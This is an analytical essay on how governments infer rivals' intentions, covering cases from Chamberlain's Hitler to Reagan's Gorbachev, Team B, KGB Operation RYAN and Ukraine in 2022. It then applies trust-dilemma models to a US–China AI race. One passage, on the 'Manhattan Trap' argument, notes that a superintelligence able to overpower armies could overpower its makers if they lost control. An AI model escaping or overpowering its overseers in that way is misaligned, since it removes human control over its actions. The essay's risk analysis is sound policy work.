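Robert Vansittart, the Foreign Office's top official in the 1930s, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to change the map of Eastern Europe soon. He based this on Hitler's writings, what German leaders told their own people, and the militarisation of German society. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, lost confidence in Germany's promises when its troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936. Neville Chamberlain, prime minister from 1937, still thought Hitler's aims were limited even after Germany annexed Austria in March 1938.

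Chamberlain believed that Hitler wanted to unite all Germans in one state, not to rule other peoples. That aim explained Hitler's moves in the Rhineland and Austria and his demand for the German-speaking Sudetenland about as well as a plan to dominate Europe did, so nobody could tell from those targets which view was right. His methods revealed more about his aims. Some Cabinet members pointed to his broken promises, and Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, was disturbed during the Sudeten crisis that Hitler was dictating terms as if he had already won a war.

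Chamberlain gave weight to his personal impression of Hitler. After their first talk in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but thought him "a man who could be relied upon" to keep his word. He told the Cabinet that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler. German records captured after the war show that Hitler had already decided to destroy Czechoslovakia by force. On 21 October, three weeks after promising at Munich to stop at the Sudetenland, Hitler ordered the army to prepare to take the rest of the country.

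German troops occupied Prague in March 1939. Halifax noted that Germany had for the first time applied its "shock tactics to the domination of non-Germans". Chamberlain had believed it would not do this, and he told the Cabinet that Britain could no longer rely on any assurance from the Nazi leaders. Yarhi-Milo thinks the occupation affected Chamberlain so strongly partly because Hitler had broken a personal promise to him.

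In July 1937 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, sensibly named a test in advance. He wrote that he was disinclined to believe Germany had aggressive aims against Britain unless it abandoned the 1935 naval agreement. But Germany could prepare for a land war without breaking that agreement, so the warning came too late.

The British Chiefs of Staff judged Germany mainly by counting its forces. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they generally assumed it would not risk one until it was ready. Seven months later the British military attaché in Berlin predicted war in the autumn of 1939, which was almost exactly right. Hitler had told his commanders in November 1937 that Germany's relative strength would decline after about 1943, so he had reason not to wait for the level of readiness that British planners thought he needed.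 However, the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the Chiefs' reports are weaker evidence of how intelligence services judge intentions.

### The Carter administration and Afghanistan

From early 1978, President Jimmy Carter's two main foreign policy advisers interpreted the same Soviet actions differently. Soviet and Cuban forces were then helping Ethiopia drive out a Somali army. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought Moscow had "a larger design in mind". Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought it was exploiting an opportunity, and Carter leaned towards Vance's view. Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, but it did not mention Soviet weapons.

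In 1979, reports of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba caused panic in Washington, and Brzezinski took the brigade as a sign of Soviet expansion. The panic subsided when officials realised that the brigade had been there since 1962. Its presence was therefore almost no evidence of a change in Soviet aims.

President Carter said the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed his view of Moscow's ultimate goals more than anything else during his time in office. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna six months earlier and believed they understood each other. Brezhnev now told him that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, which Carter considered an insult to his intelligence. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the invasion an "aberration" and thought its main motive was defensive.

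Soviet records that opened after the Cold War mostly support Vance's view. They show that a small group of leaders feared losing a communist government on their border and worried that its ruler, Hafizullah Amin, might turn to the United States. Many Americans feared that the Soviets would push on to the Persian Gulf, but historians have found no plan to do so. Carter still had good reason to be alarmed, since a state that invades a neighbour out of fear may do it again.

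In the same years, American intelligence agencies judged Soviet intentions mainly from Soviet military forces. Agencies that thought those forces were stronger also expected Moscow to be more aggressive. The joint estimate for 1980 repeated the view that Soviet leaders were confident the strategic military balance was shifting in their favour. But Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, cites the historian Mark Kramer's finding that Politburo transcripts from as early as 1980 were "full of apprehensive comments about the Soviet Union's relative power". Soviet leaders may have been confident about their missiles but worried about almost everything else, and American analysts could not have learned about those worries from missile counts.

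### Gorbachev's reassurance

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. His early proposals cost him little, but from 1987 he gave up things that a greedy state would probably have wanted to keep:

- **The INF Treaty.** In December 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each admitted the other's inspectors.
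- **Afghanistan.** The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Secretary of State George Shultz privately in September 1987 that Soviet troops would leave. Gorbachev announced it publicly in February 1988, and the last of them left a year later.
- **Political reform.** In mid-1988 Gorbachev proposed competitive elections with secret ballots, limits on terms of office and an independent judiciary.
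- **Troop cuts.** On 7 December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks within two years, without asking for anything in return. The cuts included six tank divisions stationed in Eastern Europe.

The troop cuts were probably stronger evidence than the treaty, because other Soviet missiles could still reach the targets that the destroyed ones had threatened. The tank divisions were much harder to replace. Moscow would have needed them for a surprise attack on Western Europe, and they helped it control its allies.

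| Observer | View changed | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| President Reagan | From 1987, decisively by mid-1988 | The treaty, Afghanistan, political reform, his meetings with Gorbachev |
| George Shultz, secretary of state | From 1987, decisively by mid-1988 | The same acts, and his trust in Shevardnadze |
| Caspar Weinberger, secretary of defense until November 1987 | Never | He thought no Soviet concession showed that Moscow had given up its long-term aims |
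| Joint intelligence estimates | Mid-1989 | They had treated Gorbachev's concessions as tactics to gain time and rebuild Soviet strength |

Reagan and Shultz changed their minds before Gorbachev announced the troop cuts, so those cuts cannot explain the change. The withdrawal from Afghanistan impressed them because it seemed to end the Brezhnev Doctrine, the Soviet claim that it had the right to use force to keep communist governments in power. When Reagan was asked in Moscow in mid-1988 whether the Cold War was over, he replied, "I think right now, of course."

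Reagan also relied on signs that required little sacrifice from Gorbachev. He met Gorbachev at four summits and came to consider him almost a friend. He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union and was pleased when some of them began to receive exit permits.

The intelligence agencies had a reasonable alternative explanation. A greedy Soviet Union in economic trouble might also have wanted a few years of calm if it expected to be stronger later. Kramer's evidence counts somewhat against this. He argues that Brezhnev and his two successors also saw the decline but would never have considered Gorbachev's liberalising steps, so economic weakness alone does not explain the change. In 1989 Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending troops. This was much harder to explain as a pause, because a state that planned to resume the struggle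 would be unlikely to give up its buffer.

Even then, some judgments changed slowly. President George H. W. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, began 1989 much more suspicious of Gorbachev than Reagan was when he left office. Officials did not revise their view of the military balance until the Soviet troop cuts had begun, in late 1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, a joint estimate still described the Warsaw Pact's intentions as hostile.

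The disagreements inside Washington partly support Rosato's view, in *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, that the superpowers still did not trust each other. But Reagan signed the INF Treaty several months before he was convinced that Soviet aims had changed. Inspectors would probably have discovered large-scale cheating, so signing carried little risk and required little trust.

### Impressions and inventories

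Yarhi-Milo concludes that selective attention explains the three cases best. The behaviour theory is moderately successful because invasions and withdrawals changed some leaders' minds, but it cannot explain why Vance ignored a threatening act and Weinberger ignored reassuring ones. Both hawks and doves can make this mistake. The capabilities theory explains the intelligence services' judgments fairly well but the leaders' judgments badly.

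Leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo. Experts also sometimes deferred to leaders. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, recalled that he had never met Brezhnev, so he had to concede that a president who had just met the Soviet leader might understand him better.

Chamberlain and Reagan both trusted their impressions of a rival leader, but only Reagan was right. Rapport is weak evidence because a skilled liar can also create it. Reagan had better evidence as well, although he may not have valued it for that reason. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze made promises that the Americans could check within months, and kept them. Hitler's promise to Chamberlain was about what he would do after receiving the Sudetenland, and he had broken similar promises before.

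Intelligence analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle. They assumed hostile Soviet intentions when they estimated how many weapons Moscow would build, then used those estimates as evidence of hostility. American estimates of Soviet strategic forces and defence spending in the 1980s were too high, and Yarhi-Milo thinks these overestimates contributed to the analysts' exaggerated view of Soviet hostility.

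Yarhi-Milo studied only three cases, and in all of them a democracy was judging a dictatorship. She also studied mainly joint estimates, which can hide disagreements between agencies.

### Team B

In 1976 a board of outside advisers to the president persuaded the director of central intelligence, George H. W. Bush, to have critics review the CIA's work on the Soviet Union. The panel on Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Its report is the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976).

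The experiment was one-sided from the start. According to an internal CIA memorandum, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, the experiment's purpose was to see whether the data "could reasonably support" a more threatening view of Soviet aims, and officials deliberately chose members who already held that view. That design tested only how well the evidence fit a greedy Soviet Union. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires estimating how well the evidence fits a frightened one, and Bush did not appoint another team to do that.

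Team B reasonably accused CIA analysts of *mirror-imaging*, or assuming that a rival thinks as we do. It said they thought Soviet leaders, like many Americans, had accepted that nobody could win a nuclear war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) praises Team B's report for this and argues that some of the same mistakes persist in American assessments. A 1979 Warsaw Pact exercise plan, which Poland released in 2005, partly supports Team B. In it, the alliance's armies fight their way to the Rhine in about a week, through nuclear strikes. But the plan begins with a NATO attack, so it shows how Soviet commanders expected to fight a war, not that they wanted to start one.

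Team B made a worse mistake in how it treated a lack of evidence. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways of finding submarines without using sound, but American intelligence had not found any such system in service. Team B suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one that the Americans had missed. That was possible, but the failure to find one should have made Team B at least slightly less confident that it existed.

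Some of Team B's predictions were far too high. It expected the Soviet Union to have built about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976, the year Team B warned of a relentless buildup. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff judged that virtually all of the team's criticisms "proved to be wrong", according to the encyclopedia article *Team B*.

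In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the Senate Intelligence Committee thought outside review was legitimate and that the B Team had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical matters. But it found that the panel on Soviet aims represented only "one segment of the spectrum of opinion" and spent much of its effort attacking old estimates. The committee thought one-sided leaks to the press made the exercise even less useful.

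An assessment reproduced in Nonproarchive's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (2023) lists points on which American analysts agreed despite their quarrel. One was that Soviet policy had extensive goals, which "both defensive and expansionist tendencies" in Russian history had reinforced. So they thought the Soviet Union sought both security and expansion, and mainly disagreed about how much risk it would take.

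### Operation RYAN

Soviet intelligence made a similar mistake about the United States. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began Operation RYAN, a worldwide effort to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a study for the CIA, concludes that the Soviet fear was probably genuine, though some Western observers dismissed it as propaganda. The KGB saw the balance of world forces turning against the Soviet Union.

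The KGB received funding for 300 new posts to watch for a surprise nuclear attack that the West had never contemplated, according to Unredacted (2014). The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) listed signs for officers to watch for, such as consultations between allies and measures to keep the American government working during a nuclear war. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, the catalogue contained 292 indicators, many concerning activity around official buildings in Washington, including the White House parking lot.

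A long checklist of warning signs can reinforce the fear that prompted it. Suppose each of the 292 indicators has a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, because officials work late or allies hold a meeting. About 15 will then appear in a typical month even if nobody is planning an attack. If an officer reports only the indicators he sees, he will send Moscow about 15 alarming reports a month, and his superiors may conclude that an attack is coming.

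The same 15 reports suggest a different conclusion once observers also count the 277 indicators that did not appear. If real preparations would set off half the indicators on the list, observers should see about 146. Seeing only 15 would then be strong evidence that no attack was coming. But indicators tend to appear together. A single military exercise can set off dozens of them, and so can American precautions in response to a Soviet alert.

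Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said his colleagues doubted the threat but sent the information because Moscow had asked for it. Moscow then treated their reports as confirmation. The programme continued despite years without an attack. In August 1984, the KGB explained a new early-detection system to East German intelligence (Wolf 1984, *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*).

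### How dangerous was Able Archer?

In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which commanders rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Wilson Center notes that some people consider it the most dangerous moment of the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis, while others think the danger was much smaller. Most of the East German and Soviet files the center has published on RYAN, the Soviet intelligence program to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, do not discuss the exercise.

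The case that NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983 created a serious danger of war rests partly on a secret review that a presidential advisory board completed in 1990 and the government released in 2015. The board described Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert and concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". But American intelligence analysts judged in a May 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet commanders knew they were watching an exercise, and researchers have found no record that the Politburo discussed it.

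The Soviet Union was probably not close to launching its missiles that week, although there is good evidence of a lasting Soviet fear of American attack. The alert is weak evidence of panic, since a careful military might raise its readiness during a rival's large nuclear exercise without expecting an attack. The Politburo's apparent silence seems more informative, because leaders who thought a nuclear strike was days away would very probably have discussed it. But that evidence is limited too, because the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill, a few men could have decided matters among themselves, and the available records are incomplete.

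The Soviet fear of attack surprised Reagan. He wrote in his diary that month that the Soviets were so afraid that the United States ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to attack. Like Crowe's Britain, the United States had assumed that its peaceful intentions were obvious.

### The warning before Russia invaded Ukraine

American intelligence did much better in 2021 and 2022. In November 2021 President Joe Biden sent the director of the CIA to Moscow to warn the Kremlin against invading Ukraine. In early December *The Washington Post* reported an intelligence finding that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. On 18 February 2022 Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and Russian forces attacked six days later.

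Russia could have massed troops either to invade Ukraine or to frighten it into concessions. Its medical preparations were stronger evidence of an invasion. American officials told reporters in January 2022 that Russia had moved blood supplies near the border. Stored red blood cells last only about six weeks, so a state that is bluffing has little reason to send them. The KGB had also watched Western blood supplies under RYAN, its 1980s program to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. The indicator was more useful in 2022 because there was also an army in position to attack and secret intelligence about the plan.

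France had much of the same evidence as the United States but doubted that Russia would invade. The head of its armed forces, General Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected a conquest of Ukraine to be enormously expensive and thought Russia had other options. The French were right about the cost, but Putin's decision depended on the cost he expected, and he seems to have expected a quick victory. The Americans judged Russia's intentions correctly but misjudged military capabilities, and many of their officials thought Kyiv might fall within days.

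Washington published much of what it knew about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine, which made it harder for Russia to invent a pretext but did not stop the invasion. If Putin had called off the invasion, it would have been hard to tell whether the warning had deterred him or had been wrong.

The success also shows that a government can sometimes discover a rival's current plans, although it is easier to prove that a plan exists than to prove that there is none. Discovering Russia's plans did not settle whether it attacked out of fear, ambition or both.

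### Common errors and their remedies

| Error | How it shows itself | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming one's own aims look peaceful | Crowe blamed every quarrel on Germany | Apply the same test to one's own conduct, as Sanderson did |
| Trusting a personal impression | Chamberlain set Hitler's manner above his record | Ask for promises that observers can check within months |
| Holding a belief that no evidence can change | Vance explained away an invasion, and Weinberger a withdrawal | Write down in advance what would count against the belief, and choose signs that would appear early |
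| Inferring aims from weapons in a circle | Analysts assume hostility to predict an arsenal, then cite the prediction as proof of hostility | Estimate the arsenal without assuming the aims |
| Treating missing evidence as a sign of concealment | Team B suspected a submarine detector that nobody had found | Ask how likely it is that a real one would have stayed hidden |
| Counting only alarming signs | KGB officers reported the indicators they saw | Count the missing signs too, and learn how many appear in normal times |
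| Using one's own estimate of what war would cost | French intelligence thought an invasion too expensive for Russia | Find out what the rival's leaders expect it to cost |

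## Why AI makes intentions harder to read

Before 1914, British officials could count German battleships in the shipyards and easily tell them apart from merchant ships. Observers can learn much less by looking at a rival's AI, because most of it is used to make money or do office work, and the parts that could help in a war look much the same from outside.

AI may also raise the stakes. Many strategists worry about *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. A state that built it first might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which would match skilled people at most mental tasks, could be a step toward superintelligence.

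### Chips and models with many uses

The same data centre can be used to run a chatbot or to plan cyberattacks. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are often identical in practice. To tell them apart, inspectors would need deep access to a country's military and commercial secrets. Defence and attack also overlap, since a model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own systems or break into a rival's.

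A large AI programme is therefore weak evidence of motive. Suppose 95% of greedy great powers and 90% of security-seeking ones would build huge data centres, if only to help their economies. An observer who thought there was a 40% chance that a rival was greedy should raise that estimate to only 41% after seeing the data centres. In the earlier nuclear example, finding first-strike forces raised the same estimate to 54%.

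Restraint is also harder to demonstrate with AI. A state that scraps a missile needs months or years to replace it, but a government that stops using a data centre for military work can start again the same day. A government that deletes a dangerous model may have kept a copy. A greedy state could make either concession while giving up little, so neither would reassure a rival much.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate hardware. That would help observers if everyone complied, but a greedy state would have a strong reason to hide its most threatening work among its civilian projects.

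### Counting a rival's AI

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting", and tests of what it can do are imprecise. They warn that two states could go to war with each expecting to win, for example because one doesn't know that a secret cyberattack has already crippled its forces.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is more hopeful about counting hardware. Few companies make advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, so governments can already estimate roughly how much computing power a rival has. But in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he explains that these estimates are not enough, because a country may control a data centre abroad, outsiders can't see what the chips are doing, and better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

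Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given task every year, and two states agree to use no more than 100,000 chips each. Three years later, those chips can do what 800,000 could do when the states signed, so both states could keep the agreement and still alarm each other.

Sarah Kreps thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states will know little about each other's abilities and plans. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument seems to depend more on openness than on speed, but countries that fear each other have good reason to hide their progress.

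Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that AI is so complex, opaque and fast-moving that intentions become hard to verify. She adds that Western governments often see trust as something to build through rules and transparency, while Chinese diplomats more commonly treat it as a precondition for cooperation. If that generalisation holds, a Chinese refusal to allow AI inspections is weaker evidence of greed than many Americans would assume.

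### Companies mistaken for governments

Private companies build most of the leading AI in both countries and have their own reasons to race. In 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used the announcement to argue that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

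Chinese observers have drawn similar conclusions about American companies. AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, came from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

A company's AI plans reveal almost nothing about its government's motives if the company would have pursued them for profit anyway. They still show what the state could soon do, because it can buy the results. In 2025, for example, the Pentagon awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. A government reveals more about its own plans when it pays for a dangerous capability that no commercial customer wants, though it may want the capability out of fear rather than aggression.

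The same caution applies to reassuring news. A company may promise that its models will never help anyone attack another country, but its government could buy from a competitor.

### Why past restraint may not last

A state that has not attacked its rivals for decades may have held back because it wanted nothing from them or because it feared retaliation. If 85% of greedy states and 95% of security-seeking states would have left a nuclear-armed rival alone, a peaceful record lowers the estimated probability that a state is greedy only from 40% to about 37%. A decisive advantage from AI would remove the fear of retaliation, so even this weak evidence might not help predict what the state would do next.

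*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula that shows how sharply the temptation could grow. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* the cost of mounting it. The strike pays only if the prize is worth at least

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. If the strike has a 5% chance of working, the prize has to be worth 1,920. If AI raises the chance to 90%, a prize worth about 12 is enough. A greedy state that was previously deterred could then be tempted to strike, even though its goals haven't changed.

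AI also weakens the four kinds of evidence that governments use to judge a rival.

| Evidence | How AI weakens it | What could still be informative |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Executives talk of winning the race, and foreigners may think they speak for the state | A government publicly rejects a company's promise of national dominance |
| Trade | Denying a rival chips slows its armed forces and its economy together, so fear or greed could explain it | A government lets its rival buy chips for civilian use despite some military risk |
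| Forces | Data centres look alike whatever they are for | A state keeps its military AI on separate hardware that outsiders can recognise |
| Agreements | Inspectors could miss a secret project or a copied model | A state accounts for nearly all its advanced chips and what they are doing |

### Doubts about a decisive advantage

Nobody knows whether AI could give one state this much power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI might pinpoint a rival's mobile nuclear launchers and give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale also thinks a large lead in AI could let a nuclear power disarm its rivals.

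The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that a state could not rehearse a strike on all of a rival's nuclear weapons under real conditions, and that the rival could respond with decoys, random movements or bombs smuggled into cities. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, similarly told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence limits what even a technologically much stronger state can impose on others.

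A lead might also not last long enough to exploit. Rendall and colleagues note the argument that spies could steal enough to make any advantage brief. Fearon's point about testing seems strong to anyone planning a strike today, since a single surviving missile could destroy a city. The point is less certain to hold against an intelligence far beyond our own.

Rivals may act on their fears even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, another contributor to the volume, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

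Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that such fears would lead to preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. A state that attacked out of this fear would have aggressive intent but might not be greedy.

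### Racing as a trust dilemma

Many people who want their country to race think that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this view in *Against racing to AGI*, where they represent it with a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Under these payoffs, which form a prisoner's dilemma, evidence about the rival's intentions would be useless, because a government would race even if it were certain that the other side would not.

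*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint is better than racing alone. It starts from the main premise of the people who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, rivals might attack to stop the project. An AI able to overpower a rival's armed forces could also overpower its makers if they lost control of it. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge could use it to seize power at home.

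These dangers can raise the trust threshold derived earlier. With the payoffs used there (*R* = 4 for mutual restraint, *T* = 3 for racing alone, *P* = 2 if both race and *S* = 0 for holding back alone), the threshold was two thirds. If holding back alone would leave the government at its rival's mercy, *S* might be −10. The threshold would then be 92.3%, above the 88.2% that the government reached after the verified arms cut, so it should race despite strong evidence that its rival wants only security.

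Those payoffs apply if racing is fairly safe. If it is dangerous, *T* might be 0 and *P* might be −5. The threshold then falls to 55.6%, so a government that began only 60% sure that its rival sought security would already be above it. But even a security-seeking rival may race out of fear, so before holding back, the government would also have to be about 93% sure that such a rival would trust it enough to do the same.

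| Situation | *R* | *T* | *P* | *S* | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back alone costs little | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 66.7% |
| Holding back alone is disastrous | 4 | 3 | 2 | −10 | 92.3% |
| Racing is dangerous as well | 4 | 0 | −5 | −10 | 55.6% |
| As above, but the loser fares even worse | 4 | 0 | −5 | −20 | 78.9% |

Katzke and Futerman say that the necessary confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens, which is true if nothing else changes. But the more completely the winner could dominate, the worse it is to hold back alone, and this can cancel much of the effect, as the last row shows.

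Katzke and Futerman also think imperfect verification could work. They accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, but expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centres. This may be too optimistic, since companies also want such data centres for commercial models. Katzke and Futerman note that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

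Katzke and Futerman also "assume (but do not argue for)" the claim that states put survival and security first. The assumption is fair in a reply to people who say their country must race to protect itself. But concluding that the American and Chinese governments could cooperate requires evidence that both seek security, or at least that neither is greedy enough to prefer racing alone.

Suppose racing alone has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth −20. A security-seeking state values winning safely at 5, so racing alone is worth 0 to it on average, less than the 4 it gets from mutual restraint. A greedy state that values winning at 15 gets an average of 8 from racing alone, so it will race even if it fully trusts its rival to hold back. It would prefer mutual restraint only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 31%. An observer therefore needs to know how dangerous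 the rival's leaders think superintelligence is, as well as what they want.

### Where signals of intention would matter

Roussel and colleagues built a model to find out when states would choose to pause. Two states each decide whether to race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if they win, or to pause and make their work completely safe. Four variables determine what they do:

- **The capability gap** is how far one state is ahead.
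- **The winner's advantage** runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning safely, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence** compares the harm of a catastrophe with the benefit of a safe win, which counts as 1.
- **Technological uncertainty** determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

The model has four possible outcomes. The figures in the table are calculated from its formulas for a winner-take-all contest with low uncertainty (0.1 in the model's units).

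| Outcome | What the states do | Example | Would a signal of good intentions help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Evenly matched, with a cost below about 1.6 | No, each would race even if it knew the other would pause |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Evenly matched, with a cost between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Yes |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Evenly matched, with a cost above about 8.9 | No, each would pause anyway |
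| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, and the cost is 2 | No, the follower would race even if it trusted the leader |

Signals of intention can change the result only in the Trust outcome, which begins at a lower cost if the winner gains less. With a winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1, evenly matched states could both pause once the cost passed about 0.8.

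Roussel and colleagues do not separate greedy states from security-seeking ones, but their measure of relative cost, which is how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is, can partly capture the difference. If a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, two evenly matched states can trust each other enough to pause. A greedier state that values a safe win twice as much has a relative cost of only 1.5, so it will race whatever it expects its rival to do. A greedy state and a security-seeking one could therefore agree completely about the dangers of AI and still choose differently.

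The model probably makes pausing look easier than it would be. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is certain to be safe. The states also choose only once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Real governments would have to guess how bad their rivals think a catastrophe would be, and keep guessing as the technology changed.

### Promising restraint before a shift in power

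Patell and Guest think the United States would find it very hard to promise restraint credibly if everyone expected it to gain a decisive advantage. China would face the same problem if it pulled ahead.

They call one obstacle the *power shift problem*. A promise made today has to bind a state that will later be much stronger and perhaps much richer, so a penalty that looks large now may look trivial then. This affects each kind of costly signal differently:

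- **Sunk and instalment costs** fail, as explained earlier, because a greedy state would pay them too.
- **Tying hands** usually depends on someone punishing a broken promise. American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to an adversary and made the country stronger. Foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States at all.
- **Reducible costs** look more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would destroy them if it attacked. But a dominant state might seize the chips first, or be rich enough not to miss them.

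A large enough penalty can still make a greedy state keep its promise, but it reveals motive only if such a state would rather fight now than win an advantage and leave it unused. In Patell and Guest's model, the penalty must then be at least the gain from dominance plus the cost of war. If dominance is worth 100 and war costs 20, the penalty must be at least 120.

AI worsens the *type shift problem* discussed earlier, that a restrained state may later turn greedy, because the prospect of so much power may change even the state's present leaders. Patell and Guest show that a rival should hold off attacking only if the chance of such a change is no greater than what the rival would lose from war now divided by what it would lose from being dominated later. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, the limit is 20%, so even a sincere American president could not reassure a rival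 that thought the next president had a 25% chance of being greedy.

Both problems would disappear if the United States could make itself unable to attack. Patell and Guest call measures that would do this *foreclosure guarantees*. Developers might build AI that lacked the abilities needed to dominate other countries, or that refused to use them no matter who gave the order. Engineers might also design weapons that could fire only after an enemy attacked.

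These guarantees would be very hard to provide:

- Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably.
- A rival would have to confirm that the known systems were safe and also that no secret ones existed.
- A harmless-looking research system might invent something that others could turn into a weapon.
- A safe system might help to build a successor without the same limits.

A guarantee covering all of this could also rule out much useful science, and it might lock in bad instructions as firmly as good ones.

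Patell and Guest suggest more modest steps in the meantime. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert operations, which would make it harder for a president to break a promise of restraint. Beijing would have more trouble copying this last step, because no Chinese legislature can overrule the party leadership. Even modest steps can backfire, since a rival might take new rules for AI-designed weapons as a sign that such weapons were on the way.

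Reassurance is easier if the rival is unsure that anyone will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then gain it, and a 40% chance that the United States would use it to dominate others. The chance of being dominated is 10%, below the limit of 20%, so the rival should not attack. If a technical breakthrough raised each of the first two chances to 80%, the chance of being dominated would be about 26%. The rival would then have reason to attack, although its opinion of American motives had not changed.

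## What the evidence shows about the United States and China on AI

American leaders say openly that they want to beat China at AI, while Chinese leaders say that AI must stay under human control. This contrast is weak evidence that the United States is greedy and China is not, because the United States is ahead, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to urge its rival to be cautious.

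Proof that a country was racing towards superintelligence would not show that it was greedy either, since fear could also make it race.

### American statements about winning

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States will keep its lead over China and everyone else. His administration has also announced it is pursuing "global AI dominance". These statements are more authoritative than most American talk about China because they come from the president and match the government's 2025 action plan, *Winning the Race*.

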